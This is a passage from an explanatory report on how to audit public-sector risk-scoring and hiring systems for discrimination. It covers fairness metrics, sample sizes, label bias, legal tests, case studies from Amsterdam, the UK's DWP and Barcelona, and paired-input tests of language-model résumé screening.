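A short calculation shows why the conditions conflict. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. The average score is also (1 − p)x + py, where x is the average score of people without the outcome and y is the average score of people with it. Setting the two equal gives p = x / (1 + x − y). Since x and y are the same for both groups, p must be the same too, unless x is 0 and y is 1, which makes the fraction undefined.

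A system can therefore meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. With equal base rates, the simplest way is to give everyone the same score, which is useless. With perfect prediction, everyone who has the property scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. The second exception is slightly wider for yes-or-no flags, because the false positive rate is zero in both groups whenever no flag is mistaken, even if the system misses some rule-breakers.

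Neither exception is likely in a benefits office. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if it is close to one of the exceptions. Their proof applies to any method of assigning risk, including human judgment, so an agency cannot avoid the conflict by returning to manual selection.

### How many people a comparison needs

An auditor usually has a limited number of cases, and chance alone will produce gaps between groups that the system treats identically. Statisticians commonly plan a test at the 5 percent level, which means that a system with no real gap would fail it one time in twenty. They also want 80 percent power, or an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of a given size. For two rates, r₁ and r₂, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

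n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / (r₁ − r₂)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. An auditor needs about 3,200 people per group to distinguish a rate of 10 percent from a rate of 8 percent, a ratio of 0.80, and about 430 per group to distinguish 10 percent from 5 percent.

With only 300 people in each group, the auditor would have roughly a one in seven chance of detecting a real gap between rates of 10 and 8 percent. A system can therefore pass a fairness test for a small minority because the sample is too small to reveal the gap reliably. If those were the observed rates, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from 2.6 percentage points in one group's favour to 6.6 in the other's. An operator who reports "no significant difference" on this evidence has given little reason to believe that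 the rates are equal.

To measure the false positive rate, the auditor needs 3,200 honest people in each group and some way of knowing that they are honest. To measure the false discovery rate, the auditor needs 3,200 flagged people in each group, which takes 32,000 applicants per group if the system flags one in ten.

Small samples can weaken a complainant's case. Constangy's *Woefully thin statistics doom adverse impact claim* describes a US case in which a man argued that a promotion process disadvantaged men. The judge found his statistical evidence insufficient, partly because the sample was small.

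In very large samples, a difference can be statistically significant even when it is too small to matter. If an agency flags 10.0 percent of one group of 500,000 people and 9.8 percent of another group the same size, the difference is highly significant, although the ratio is 0.98 and few people would object to it. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. With eight independent comparisons at the 5 percent level, a fair system has about a one in three chance of failing at least one. An audit is more useful if it reports each gap with its confidence interval and compares that interval with a limit the deployer set in advance.

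### When the recorded truth is wrong

All of these measures except the flag rate depend on knowing who really broke the rules. Public bodies usually have only a record of what officials found or decided, and those officials may have been biased. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that in the 1980s used its past admission decisions to develop a program for sorting applicants. The program reproduced the earlier selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background. An auditor who tested it against those decisions would probably have found it accurate.

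Records also depend on where officials look. Suppose 200 people in each example group broke the rules, but inspectors visited Group B's neighbourhoods less often and found only half of the cases there. The records would show base rates of 20 and 10 percent, as in the table. The agency could then cite the difference in base rates to explain why honest people in Group A face more investigations, when its own inspections had produced that difference. Some of the flags recorded as mistaken in Group B would also be correct.

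The COMPAS data may have a similar flaw. Chouldechova notes that US police solved only 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes in the latest figures she had, so some defendants recorded as not reoffending probably did. If police catch reoffenders from one group more often than those from another, comparing the groups' error rates may be misleading.

Checking calibration does not help, because it compares the scores with the same faulty records. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, call this problem label bias and say it has no easy solution. They say developers try to reduce it by predicting outcomes that officials record more evenly, such as arrests for violent crime instead of minor offences. A benefits agency could count only overpayments that survived an appeal. It could also have staff investigate a random sample of claims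 without seeing the scores, although they would still bring their own prejudices.

### Comparing success rates among flagged people

Auditors often have results only for the people officials investigated. They can still compare how often investigations succeeded across groups. Researchers call this method, which the economist Gary Becker proposed, an outcome test. If police searches of Black drivers find drugs or weapons less often than searches of white drivers, the police may be searching Black drivers on weaker suspicion.

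This reasoning can fail when risk is distributed differently within each group. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives an example in which every white driver has either a 1 percent or a 75 percent chance of carrying contraband, and every Black driver has either a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance. Officers search anyone whose chance is at least 10 percent, regardless of race, yet 75 percent of searches of white drivers find contraband, compared with 50 percent of searches of Black drivers. The outcome test would wrongly suggest discrimination against Black drivers.

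Success rates can be a misleading test for unequal standards. Such standards affect people whose risk is close to the cut-off, but a success rate is an average that also includes people far above it. This is called the infra-marginality problem.

The test can even identify the wrong group as the victim of discrimination. Simoiu and colleagues constructed two situations with identical statistics. In both, officers search 71 percent of red drivers and succeed in 39 percent of those searches, while they search 64 percent of blue drivers and succeed in 44 percent. In the first situation, officers search red drivers when the chance of success is at least 30 percent and blue drivers when it is at least 35 percent, so they discriminate against red drivers. In the second, the threshold for blue drivers is 25 percent instead, so they discriminate against blue drivers.

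Simoiu and colleagues developed a statistical model that estimates the cut-offs and the spread of risk. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest police departments in North Carolina and found that the simpler outcome test can give misleading results in practice. Their model requires assumptions about the shape of the risk distributions, which an auditor cannot observe directly.

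A false positive rate can also fall without fewer people being wrongly flagged. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) points out that the police could lower their false positive rate by arresting more innocent people and rating them as low risk. Similarly, if a benefits agency screened another 800 people in Group A, all obviously honest pensioners, and flagged none of them, the group's rate would fall from 15 to 7.5 percent, but the same 120 people would still face needless investigations.

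Requiring equal false discovery rates for two groups can also raise the rate for both, as it did in one artificial dataset in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019).

A model is easier to audit than police officers in one respect, because its cut-off is usually written down. The auditor can check whether people just above it carry the same risk in each group. But even accurate scores can hide discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that scores applicants only by neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. Its scores can be calibrated for both white and minority applicants, and the bank can still use them to refuse creditworthy people in poorer areas.

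### What the law asks

The best-known numerical limit is the four-fifths rule, which comes from US employment law. Under guidelines published by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Smaller gaps can also count if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and larger gaps may not count if they are based on small numbers.

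*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) traces the rule to California in 1972. By one participant's account, it was a compromise between people who wanted 70 percent and people who wanted 90. It gave officials without statistical training a quick way to decide which employers to examine. The federal agencies explained that it was not a legal definition. US courts give more weight to significance tests, and one federal court held that an employer could not defeat a discrimination claim just by satisfying the rule.

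The rule is also unreliable for small groups. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* found that the rule misses many cases of discrimination and often flags fair practices as discriminatory. If 50 people from each of two groups take a fair test that 20 percent of all candidates pass, chance alone will produce a ratio below 0.80 more than half the time.

The four-fifths rule is also hard to apply to fraud detection, because it was written for selection into jobs, where being selected is the favourable outcome. In fraud detection, the favourable outcome is not being flagged. In the worked example, Group B's flag rate is half of Group A's, so the system falls far outside the four-fifths limit if flag rates are compared. The same system passes if the favourable outcomes are compared, because 76 percent of Group A and 88 percent of Group B are not flagged, a ratio of 0.86.

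In US law, a gap can start a case of disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination, but the employer can still defend the practice as necessary. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion, because the requirement excluded many Black workers and had little to do with doing the job well. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that the requirement would have been legal if the job had needed it.

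US agencies are now retreating from such cases. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, will no longer pursue discrimination cases without evidence of intent, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Appel (2026) also reported on the policy change in August, in *FTC pares back disparate impact*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* describes a proposal to rescind decades-old hiring guidelines, presumably the ones that contain the four-fifths rule. Agencies cannot repeal the underlying statutes, so workers can still sue.

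European law has no general four-fifths rule. In indirect discrimination cases, once a group has shown a disadvantage, the court asks whether the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A ratio of 1.1 between groups might be unlawful if the harm is serious and easy to avoid, while a ratio of 2 might be lawful if no less harmful method would work. Flag rates and false positive rates help show the disadvantage. To judge the justification, an auditor also needs to know how often the flags are correct and how well the alternatives perform.

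A disadvantage may not appear in error rates. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyses systems that withhold a prediction from the official when the model is too uncertain. Models are often less certain about minorities because they have less data on them, so people in these groups may wait longer for a decision and depend more on one official's judgment. The paper argues that this can be unlawful under the UK's Equality Act 2010, even though the limit on uncertainty is the same for everyone. It also argues that showing every prediction, with a warning on the uncertain ones, is easier to justify.

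### How to choose a measure

Any agency that uses such a system has to choose, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check and the UK government did with its benefit fraud model. Corbett-Davies and Goel would start from the costs of errors instead of equalising any rate. In their simplest case, an official should act when a person's risk is at least the cost of acting divided by the benefit of acting correctly. If preventing a crime is worth twice the cost of detaining someone, a court should detain defendants whose risk is 50 percent or more. If investigating a claim costs the claimant and the agency 300 euros in total and recovering an overpayment is worth 1,000 euros, the cut-off is 30 percent for everyone.

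Corbett-Davies and Goel would treat people with equal risk equally, and they accept that false positive rates will then differ between groups. They would include a protected characteristic if it made the risk estimates more accurate. In Broward County, fewer than 50 percent of women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of men with the same score, so a score that ignores sex exaggerates the risk for women. In Europe, men could bring a claim of direct discrimination against a benefits agency that adjusted its scores for sex.

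The approach needs accurate estimates of risk, which biased records can't provide. Someone must also quantify the distress a decision would cause people they don't know, and this may vary from person to person. A home visit may be a nuisance to one claimant but terrifying to a refugee who fled a police state. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that such burdens can vary between people, and that this might justify different cut-offs for different groups.

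Another option is to choose the measure that a court would consider. The results are then useful to a claimant or a regulator, but the law covers only some kinds of unfairness. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that an AI system can sort people into new categories that don't correspond to any protected characteristic, so most discrimination laws would not apply.

A third view is that the people who bear the errors should choose. They know best how an investigation affects them, but they disagree with each other, and small groups could be outvoted. In the worked example, honest people in Group A would benefit from a lower false positive rate, while those in Group B would be worse off if the agency equalised the rates by investigating 75 more of them.

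Whoever chooses the fairness measure, the agency should publish the four outcome counts for every group large enough to protect people's privacy. Outsiders can calculate all the other measures from these counts, so anyone could still base a complaint on a measure the agency did not prefer.

None of these measures can establish whether a policy is legitimate. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. Suppose an agency demands repayments under a rule that has no basis in law, and its system applies the rule with equal accuracy to two groups with equal base rates. Every rate ratio would be 1.0, so the system could pass a fairness test even though its records would list people who owed nothing as true positives. An auditor therefore has to check the legal basis first.

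## What case records show about discrimination

Few public bodies have tested their models for discrimination on real decisions and let outsiders see the results. Amsterdam did so with Smart Check, its model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The UK's benefits department published a fairness assessment of a fraud model in 2025. In Barcelona, an outside auditor traced job candidates through every stage of a public employment agency's hiring process. Each audit found gaps between groups that it could not fully explain, mostly because the records were incomplete.

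### Amsterdam's first model

Amsterdam's Smart Check model used 15 inputs and a cut-off of 0.56. The city trained it on past investigations, so it may have learned the caseworkers' biases, as Lighthouse Reports points out.

The table shows how the first version treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports published the percentages, and the ratios follow from them.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Ratio (non-Dutch / Dutch) |
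|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.58% | 53.04% | 1.53 |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | 1.29 |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | 1.70 |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | 0.84 |

On the first three measures non-Dutch applicants did worse. On the fourth, Dutch applicants did, because the flags against them were more often mistaken.

Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate as too focused on the model's efficiency. The problem also looked smaller under the chosen measure than it would have under the false positive rate, where the ratio was 1.70, although an honest non-Dutch applicant would probably care more about that rate.

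These figures imply that caseworkers had judged about 47 percent of the Dutch applications and 60 percent of the non-Dutch ones to be worth investigating. Even if the model had been equally good at assessing both groups, that difference in base rates would have produced a false positive ratio of about 1.67, almost the whole observed gap. So it matters most whether the caseworkers were right. If they were too suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, some of the flags counted as correct for that group were also mistakes.

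Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 percent more often than citizens. The manual process had different biases. Officials wrongly investigated women more often than men, and apparently Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

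### How reweighting changed the model

The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. It gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one among applications that caseworkers had found worth investigating, and did the reverse among the other applications.

An invented example with 1,000 past cases shows how this works. It uses a standard formula, and the city's own weights may have differed. Each weight is the number of cases expected if nationality and the caseworkers' verdict were unrelated, divided by the actual number.

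| Nationality and verdict | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 280 | 1.11 | 312 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 320 | 0.90 | 288 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 240 | 0.87 | 208 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 160 | 1.20 | 192 |

Before weighting, 47 percent of the Western cases and 60 percent of the non-Western cases were worth investigating. After weighting, the share is 52 percent for both groups, so a proxy for nationality is much less useful to the model as a sign of risk. This is a good correction if the original difference came from prejudice, but if the difference was real, the model learns something false about both groups. The training data doesn't show which is true.

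Amsterdam reweighted its model to correct only for nationality. The new version had nearly equal false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants, but the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. The first version had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and this disparity widened after the change.

### The pilot reversed the bias

From June to August 2023, the reweighted model screened all new applications, this time with real consequences. It now erred more often against women and Dutch applicants, and it led to more investigations. The city had wanted a higher share of investigations to end in rejection, but the share that uncovered problems stayed about the same.

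The model flagged too many applicants, probably because cases worth investigating were far more common in its training data than among ordinary applicants, which made its scores too high for the cut-off. Lighthouse Reports argues that the city could easily have raised the cut-off, but that the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Chance may have played a part, because three months of applications from one city make a small sample once split into groups. The pilot's errors also resembled those of the old manual process, which had been harder on women and Dutch applicants. Officials still decided which flags were mistaken, so their habits could have shaped the results as much as the model did. The city could not check this because the model had completely replaced manual screening. Leaving a random tenth of the applications to the old process would have given it a comparison.

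According to Lighthouse Reports' technical account, Amsterdam announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot. A companion article, *The Limits of Ethical AI*, says the city shelved the whole project in the fall of 2024, "nearly a year" after the reporting began. The 2024 date is probably a slip, because the reporters approached the city in early 2023, and nearly a year after that is late 2023. By the time the project stopped, the city had spent hundreds of thousands of euros and consulted a council of welfare recipients, who sharply criticised the project.

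### Running the auditor's code on the city's data

The city ran the journalists' tests and returned only totals, an arrangement known as remote access. The journalists received the four outcome counts for each group in the training data, the test before the pilot and the pilot, and for the model before and after reweighting. These counts let them follow a bias from one stage to the next, which a single fairness report would not have allowed.

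The method has limits besides the need to trust the city. Totals for women and totals for non-Western applicants don't show how the model treated non-Western women, so an auditor has to request every combination of groups in advance. The city also could not recreate its original division of the data into training and test cases, and some of its new results differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding would explain. A deployer can prevent this with little effort by keeping a fixed copy of the data and code behind every published figure. An auditor could also ask a regulator to watch the tests run, which would reduce the need for trust.

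### The UK's Universal Credit advances model

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants who cannot wait for their first payment can ask for an advance, which they repay. According to the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine learning model since May 2022 to flag requests that may be fraudulent. A member of staff then approves or refuses each flagged request.

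DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) reports a fairness assessment of the model for the year to March 2025. It gives two ratios for each group. The referral ratio compares how often the model flagged the group's requests with how often it flagged those of a comparison group. The correct-referral ratio compares how often staff refused the flagged requests from the two groups. The comparison group for age is people aged 35 to 44, the largest age group. The last two columns show estimates of how often the model wrongly flagged each group, relative to its comparison group, under two assumptions.

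| Group | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio | Wrongful referral, if 10% of the comparison group's flags were correct | Wrongful referral, if 50% were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Aged 25–34 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Aged 45–54 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Non-UK nationals (compared with UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
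| Couples (compared with single claimants) | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

Estimates are necessary because the department published the ratios without the underlying rates. Suppose the model flagged 100 of every 10,000 requests from people aged 35 to 44, and half of those flags were correct. It would have flagged 280 of every 10,000 requests from people aged 55 to 65, and only 29 percent of those flags (0.58 times 50 percent) would have been correct. That would mean 199 mistaken flags in the older group and 50 in the younger, so people aged 55 to 65 would be about four times as likely to face a wrongful referral. This ratio depends on the assumed share of correct flags, but it cannot be lower than 2.80.

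The 1 percent flag rate in this example is realistic. The model flagged people aged 66 or older 49.24 times as often as the comparison group. Since no flag rate can exceed 100 percent, the comparison group's rate was at most about 2 percent. The department rightly urges caution about the result for the oldest group, which makes up only 0.1 percent of the data.

DWP treats it as a good sign when both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1, since a group with more fraudulent requests should have more flags. This test is too lenient. Couples passed it because both their ratios were below 1, but flags against them were correct only about a quarter as often as flags against single claimants. If more than about a fifth of the flags against single claimants were correct, the model wrongly flagged couples more often than single claimants, even though it flagged couples less often overall.

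### What the department could not test

Age was the only protected characteristic that the Department for Work and Pensions assessed, because it had too little data to check for bias by sex, race or disability. It knew claimants' ages from their dates of birth. Universal Credit claimants can answer optional questions about characteristics such as ethnicity, but the department analyses the answers only if at least 70 percent of the relevant group responded. Fewer than 70 percent of the claimants flagged as high risk had done so.

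The department also analysed nationality, but described it as outside the list of protected characteristics. That is doubtful, because section 9 of the Equality Act 2010 defines race to include nationality. The referral ratio of 2.27 for non-UK nationals may therefore directly support a claim of indirect race discrimination, which the department would have to justify. The flags against UK and non-UK nationals were about equally reliable, which would help the department's case.

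### Blinded referrals

DWP has a safeguard that Amsterdam lacked. It sends staff a mix of high-risk requests and randomly selected low-risk ones. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its public record of the system, staff do not see a risk score and do not know that a model made the referral.

Officials who are blinded to the score cannot defer to it, and checking random cases uncovers some of the fraud that the model missed. DWP also uses the random cases to measure the model's performance. Staff confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often among high-risk requests as in a random sample.

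It is unclear how DWP calculated the 2.9 ratio. DWP says it combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample had been high-risk requests, the ratio could not have exceeded 2, because the sample's fraud rate would have been at least half the high-risk rate. Presumably DWP took the same percentage of each kind, or adjusted the result afterwards. Either way, a model that is 2.9 times better than chance could still be wrong about most of the people it flags. For example, if 5 percent of all requests were fraudulent, 14.5 percent of its flags would be correct.

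Even with blinding, staff may see a foreign name or a date of birth and judge the request more harshly. Since DWP counts every refusal as a correct referral, an unjustified refusal makes the model look more accurate. The near-equal results for UK and non-UK nationals are reassuring only if staff treated the two groups alike. The department could test this by removing names and nationalities from a sample of closed cases and asking other staff to decide them again.

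### The department's defence and its critics

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. It argued that a person makes every decision, that a refused claimant can apply again, and that the main Universal Credit claim continues separately. Flagged requests that staff approved took a median of one day longer to pay. DWP also pointed out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so fraudulent requests may resemble those of an honest group. Checking everyone instead would delay far more people. DWP still promised to retrain the model to reduce the gaps by age and nationality.

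Some of this is persuasive, because the online service for advances attracted an estimated 100,000 fraudulent claims in its first year and a half, and some response was needed. But the median delay leaves out honest people whom staff refused, and the argument about fraudsters does not help an honest 60-year-old whose request looks like a fraudulent one.

Critics doubt that the model achieves enough to justify these burdens. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reported that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years. It did so through about 7,000 refusals, or roughly 2,300 a year, compared with 1.4 million advances paid in 2024–25. DWP did not disclose what the model cost. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, said the small savings raised questions about proportionality. DWP says its wider controls indirectly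 prevented much more fraud. Amnesty International objected that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination, and then used this as an excuse.

Amnesty's objection seems stronger. Savings could increase as the model improves, but retraining will not reveal how it treats disabled people if the department has no data on them. The gaps by age were not new. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* describes an earlier stage when the department ran weekly fairness checks because of evidence of bias towards older claimants.

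The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed its own inquiry in August 2026. In *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), the IMA writes that it was assured, on the basis of classified material, that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. This addresses direct discrimination but does not explain why the model flagged non-UK nationals more than twice as often. Other inputs could produce that disparity even if the model does not use nationality.

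On 10 July 2026 the department's permanent secretary, its most senior official, wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee about the model's effectiveness. The committee published the letter in September as DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). Trendall had reported in April that the effectiveness assessment would include details of the retraining. However, a retrained model could catch more fraud without closing the gaps, so the most useful comparison would be new values for the referral ratios, which were 2.80 and 2.27.

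In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation and how the results differed by protected characteristic. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the reply, which gave no figures but stated that DWP does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with the advances model only if a staff review before payment does not count as an investigation. Auditors should therefore ask about every case that a model selects for extra checks, whatever the agency calls those checks.

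The department is expanding its use of such models. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department was testing a model that picks existing claims for Targeted Case Reviews, with staff making all decisions. These reviews check whether people receive the right amount, and according to the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* they can find underpayments as well as overpayments and fraud. An audit of this model should count the three results separately, because a review that ends with a higher payment does not burden a claimant in the same way as one that finds nothing.

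### Barcelona: auditing the whole process

Amsterdam and DWP compared a model's flags with officials' verdicts. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined recruitment through Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, from the employer's vacancy to the final hire. The data contain about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The agency's analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and send shortlists to employers.

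| Stage | What happens | What the agency does not record or know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An employer submits a vacancy | Whether its requirements needlessly exclude some groups |
| 2 | The agency assigns an analyst | How analysts' decisions compare |
| 3 | The analyst chooses search terms | Which terms the analyst chose |
| 4 | The analyst searches TalentClue | Which filters the analyst used, and how the platform ranks people |
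| 5 | The platform returns profiles | Whom it left out |
| 6 | The analyst makes a shortlist | The reasons for including or rejecting someone |
| 7 | The employer interviews and hires | Systematic information on what happened next |

The shortlists were less equal than the pool of registered candidates or the group hired. Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant, so comparing only those two stages would have revealed little wrong with the process.

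| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

The disadvantage for women was concentrated in full-time and better-paid jobs. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0 percent of the candidates matched to vacancies but 14.6 percent of those shortlisted. In healthcare, their share rose between matching and shortlisting. The agency also matched women to vacancies with minimum salaries that were on average €1,147 lower than those for men, and the gap persisted in 15 of 20 sectors.

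The equal hiring figures are weaker evidence than they look. Barcelona Activa does not systematically learn what employers decide, and it forwarded few candidates to them (only about one in 200 entries for Spanish candidates). With so few cases, a moderate gap between men and women could easily not be statistically significant.

An audit of the whole process can also find missing groups. The data contain no candidates aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6 percent of the city's labour force. A rate ratio cannot reveal this, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate. Galdón-Clavell found the gap by comparing the candidates with official labour statistics. Older people may not have registered, analysts or employers may have excluded them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

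### Why the cause remains unknown

Galdón-Clavell stresses that the audit can't separate the effects of who the candidates were, how TalentClue filtered them and what the analysts did. If the men had more relevant experience, some of the gap in shortlisting might be justified, but the data do not include experience or qualifications. TalentClue kept its matching method secret from the agency and the auditor. Analysts could filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did.

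The missing search terms are especially important because two analysts filling the same vacancy might search for "site manager" and "project coordinator" and receive very different lists. If the terms were logged, an auditor could repeat each search and count the men and women it returned. A list of the people each search left out would let the auditor check whether women were excluded before an analyst saw them.

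Women's preferences could contribute to the gap in full-time jobs. The paper rules this out because analysts choose which vacancies to match people to, but candidates may have told the agency what hours they wanted, and one of the paper's charts refers to the role each person "applied to".

Some of the figures also need checking. The paper reports that 24 percent of records lack gender, but it also counts more than 240,000 entries each for men and women, which leaves very few with no gender recorded. It gives a forwarding rate of 0.077 percent for non-EU candidates and a group size of 242, but one person out of 242 is 0.4 percent. The numbers may refer to different units, such as people and entries. Men's shortlisting rate was 11.89 percent overall but below 9.5 percent in every salary band, so the bands must omit many entries, presumably those without a recorded salary.

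The result for non-binary candidates is uncertain for another reason, which is that it rests on few cases. Analysts shortlisted them 0.295 times as often as men, but this amounts to about ten shortlistings from 285 entries. The gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but its exact size is highly uncertain.

### Inputs, borrowed data and prediction targets

In Rotterdam, Lighthouse Reports found a model that ranked welfare recipients partly by their clothing and fluency in Dutch. These inputs raised serious concerns before anyone calculated an error rate. The city told the journalists that it had never tested for bias against vulnerable groups.

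The Dutch student grant agency, DUO, used a risk profile to find students who falsely claimed to live away from their parents. The profile was based on type of education, age and distance to the parents' home, but not ethnic background, which the agency did not record. In 2024 Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, obtained totals by migration background from the national statistics office. These totals showed that the agency had disproportionately selected students with a non-European background. A statistics office can therefore help auditors test for discrimination without giving the agency anyone's ethnicity.

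Sweden's social insurance agency refused to give journalists details of a model it used to check claims by parents caring for sick children, so the journalists obtained data from the inspectorate that supervises the agency. The data included claims the model had flagged and a random sample that also covered people it had not flagged. The journalists found that the model had wrongly flagged women and people with a foreign background disproportionately often.

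A 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues shows how to detect a badly chosen prediction target. They examined an American health algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs, and counted the chronic conditions of Black and white patients with the same score. At the score above which patients automatically qualified for consideration, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients 3.8, even though the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups.

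An auditor can use the same method on other risk scores by taking people with equal scores and comparing them on an outcome closer to the system's real purpose. Smart Check predicted whether caseworkers would find an application worth investigating, but the city needed to know whether the applicant was entitled to the money. An auditor could have compared the final decisions, including appeals, for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants with similar scores.

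### Missing data, biased labels, drift and access

Agencies can audit for discrimination even when group data is incomplete. Suppose a model flags 1,000 people, 650 of them state their ethnicity, and 130 of those are Black. The true share of Black people among those flagged is between 13 percent, if none of the other 350 are Black, and 48 percent, if all of them are. The range is wide, so DWP's caution is understandable, but if Black people made up only 5 percent of all applicants, even 13 percent would show that the model flagged them disproportionately. An agency that publishes nothing below a 70 percent response rate would never discover this. It could calculate the range and then survey a sample of the people who did not answer.

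Biased labels are harder to deal with because more data of the same kind will not correct them. Using appeal results to correct them would still mislead an auditor if some groups rarely appeal, because wrongful refusals of people in those groups would stay in the records as correct decisions.

A fairness result can also go out of date when the applicants, the staff or the model change. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Overall rates halved in the same period, from about 18 to 9 percent, which alone would narrow the gap. But women's relative chances also improved. With roughly equal numbers of men and women, the ratio of women's shortlisting rate to men's rose from about 0.7 to 0.87. A single figure for all five years would not show this change. Auditors should calculate results for each year or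 quarter, and agencies should record the date and model version with every decision.

Others can confirm these findings only if they have access to the evidence. Amsterdam gave journalists enough information to publish figures that others can recalculate and dispute. The IMA saw classified material but could publish only its conclusion. DWP has a legitimate reason to withhold details that would help fraudsters, but the numbers of people flagged, approved and refused in each age group would help them little. Readers could use those counts to calculate whether older claimants were three or four times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

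## Testing a system with controlled inputs

An auditor who cannot get complete records can create test cases instead. In a paired-input test, the auditor writes two versions of a case that differ only in a sign of group membership, such as a name. The auditor then runs both through the system and compares the results. Social scientists have tested employers and landlords this way for at least fifty years, and call the method a correspondence experiment.

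A paired test can isolate the system's own response, which audits of real cases usually cannot do. In Barcelona, nobody had recorded relevant experience, so the auditor could not tell whether men had more of it than women. A paired test keeps experience the same in both versions.

### Eight versions of each teacher

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) applied the method to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They obtained applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district through a public records request and used the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. As far as they knew, the district did not use AI to select teachers, so they built their own simple screening system.

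They first had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rate the real applicants from 1 to 5. If the district had interviewed only people rated 5, Black and Hispanic applicants would have done better than white ones. With a cut-off of 4, white applicants would have done better, and with a cut-off of 3 there would have been almost no gap. The estimates were imprecise, and even a clear gap could have reflected real differences in qualifications. The researchers therefore ran an experiment, which shows the usual steps of the method.

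1. They built matched inputs. Each application became eight, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, with different names, titles and pronouns. They removed details that could contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband.
2. They checked that the models noticed the signal by asking them to state each applicant's race and sex. The answers usually matched the intended identity in more than 90 percent of cases. Without this check, a finding of no bias might only mean that the model had ignored the names.
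3. They ran all the versions through each model, about 6,400 applications in total.
4. They compared the ratings of versions based on the same application, so that differences between applicants cancelled out.

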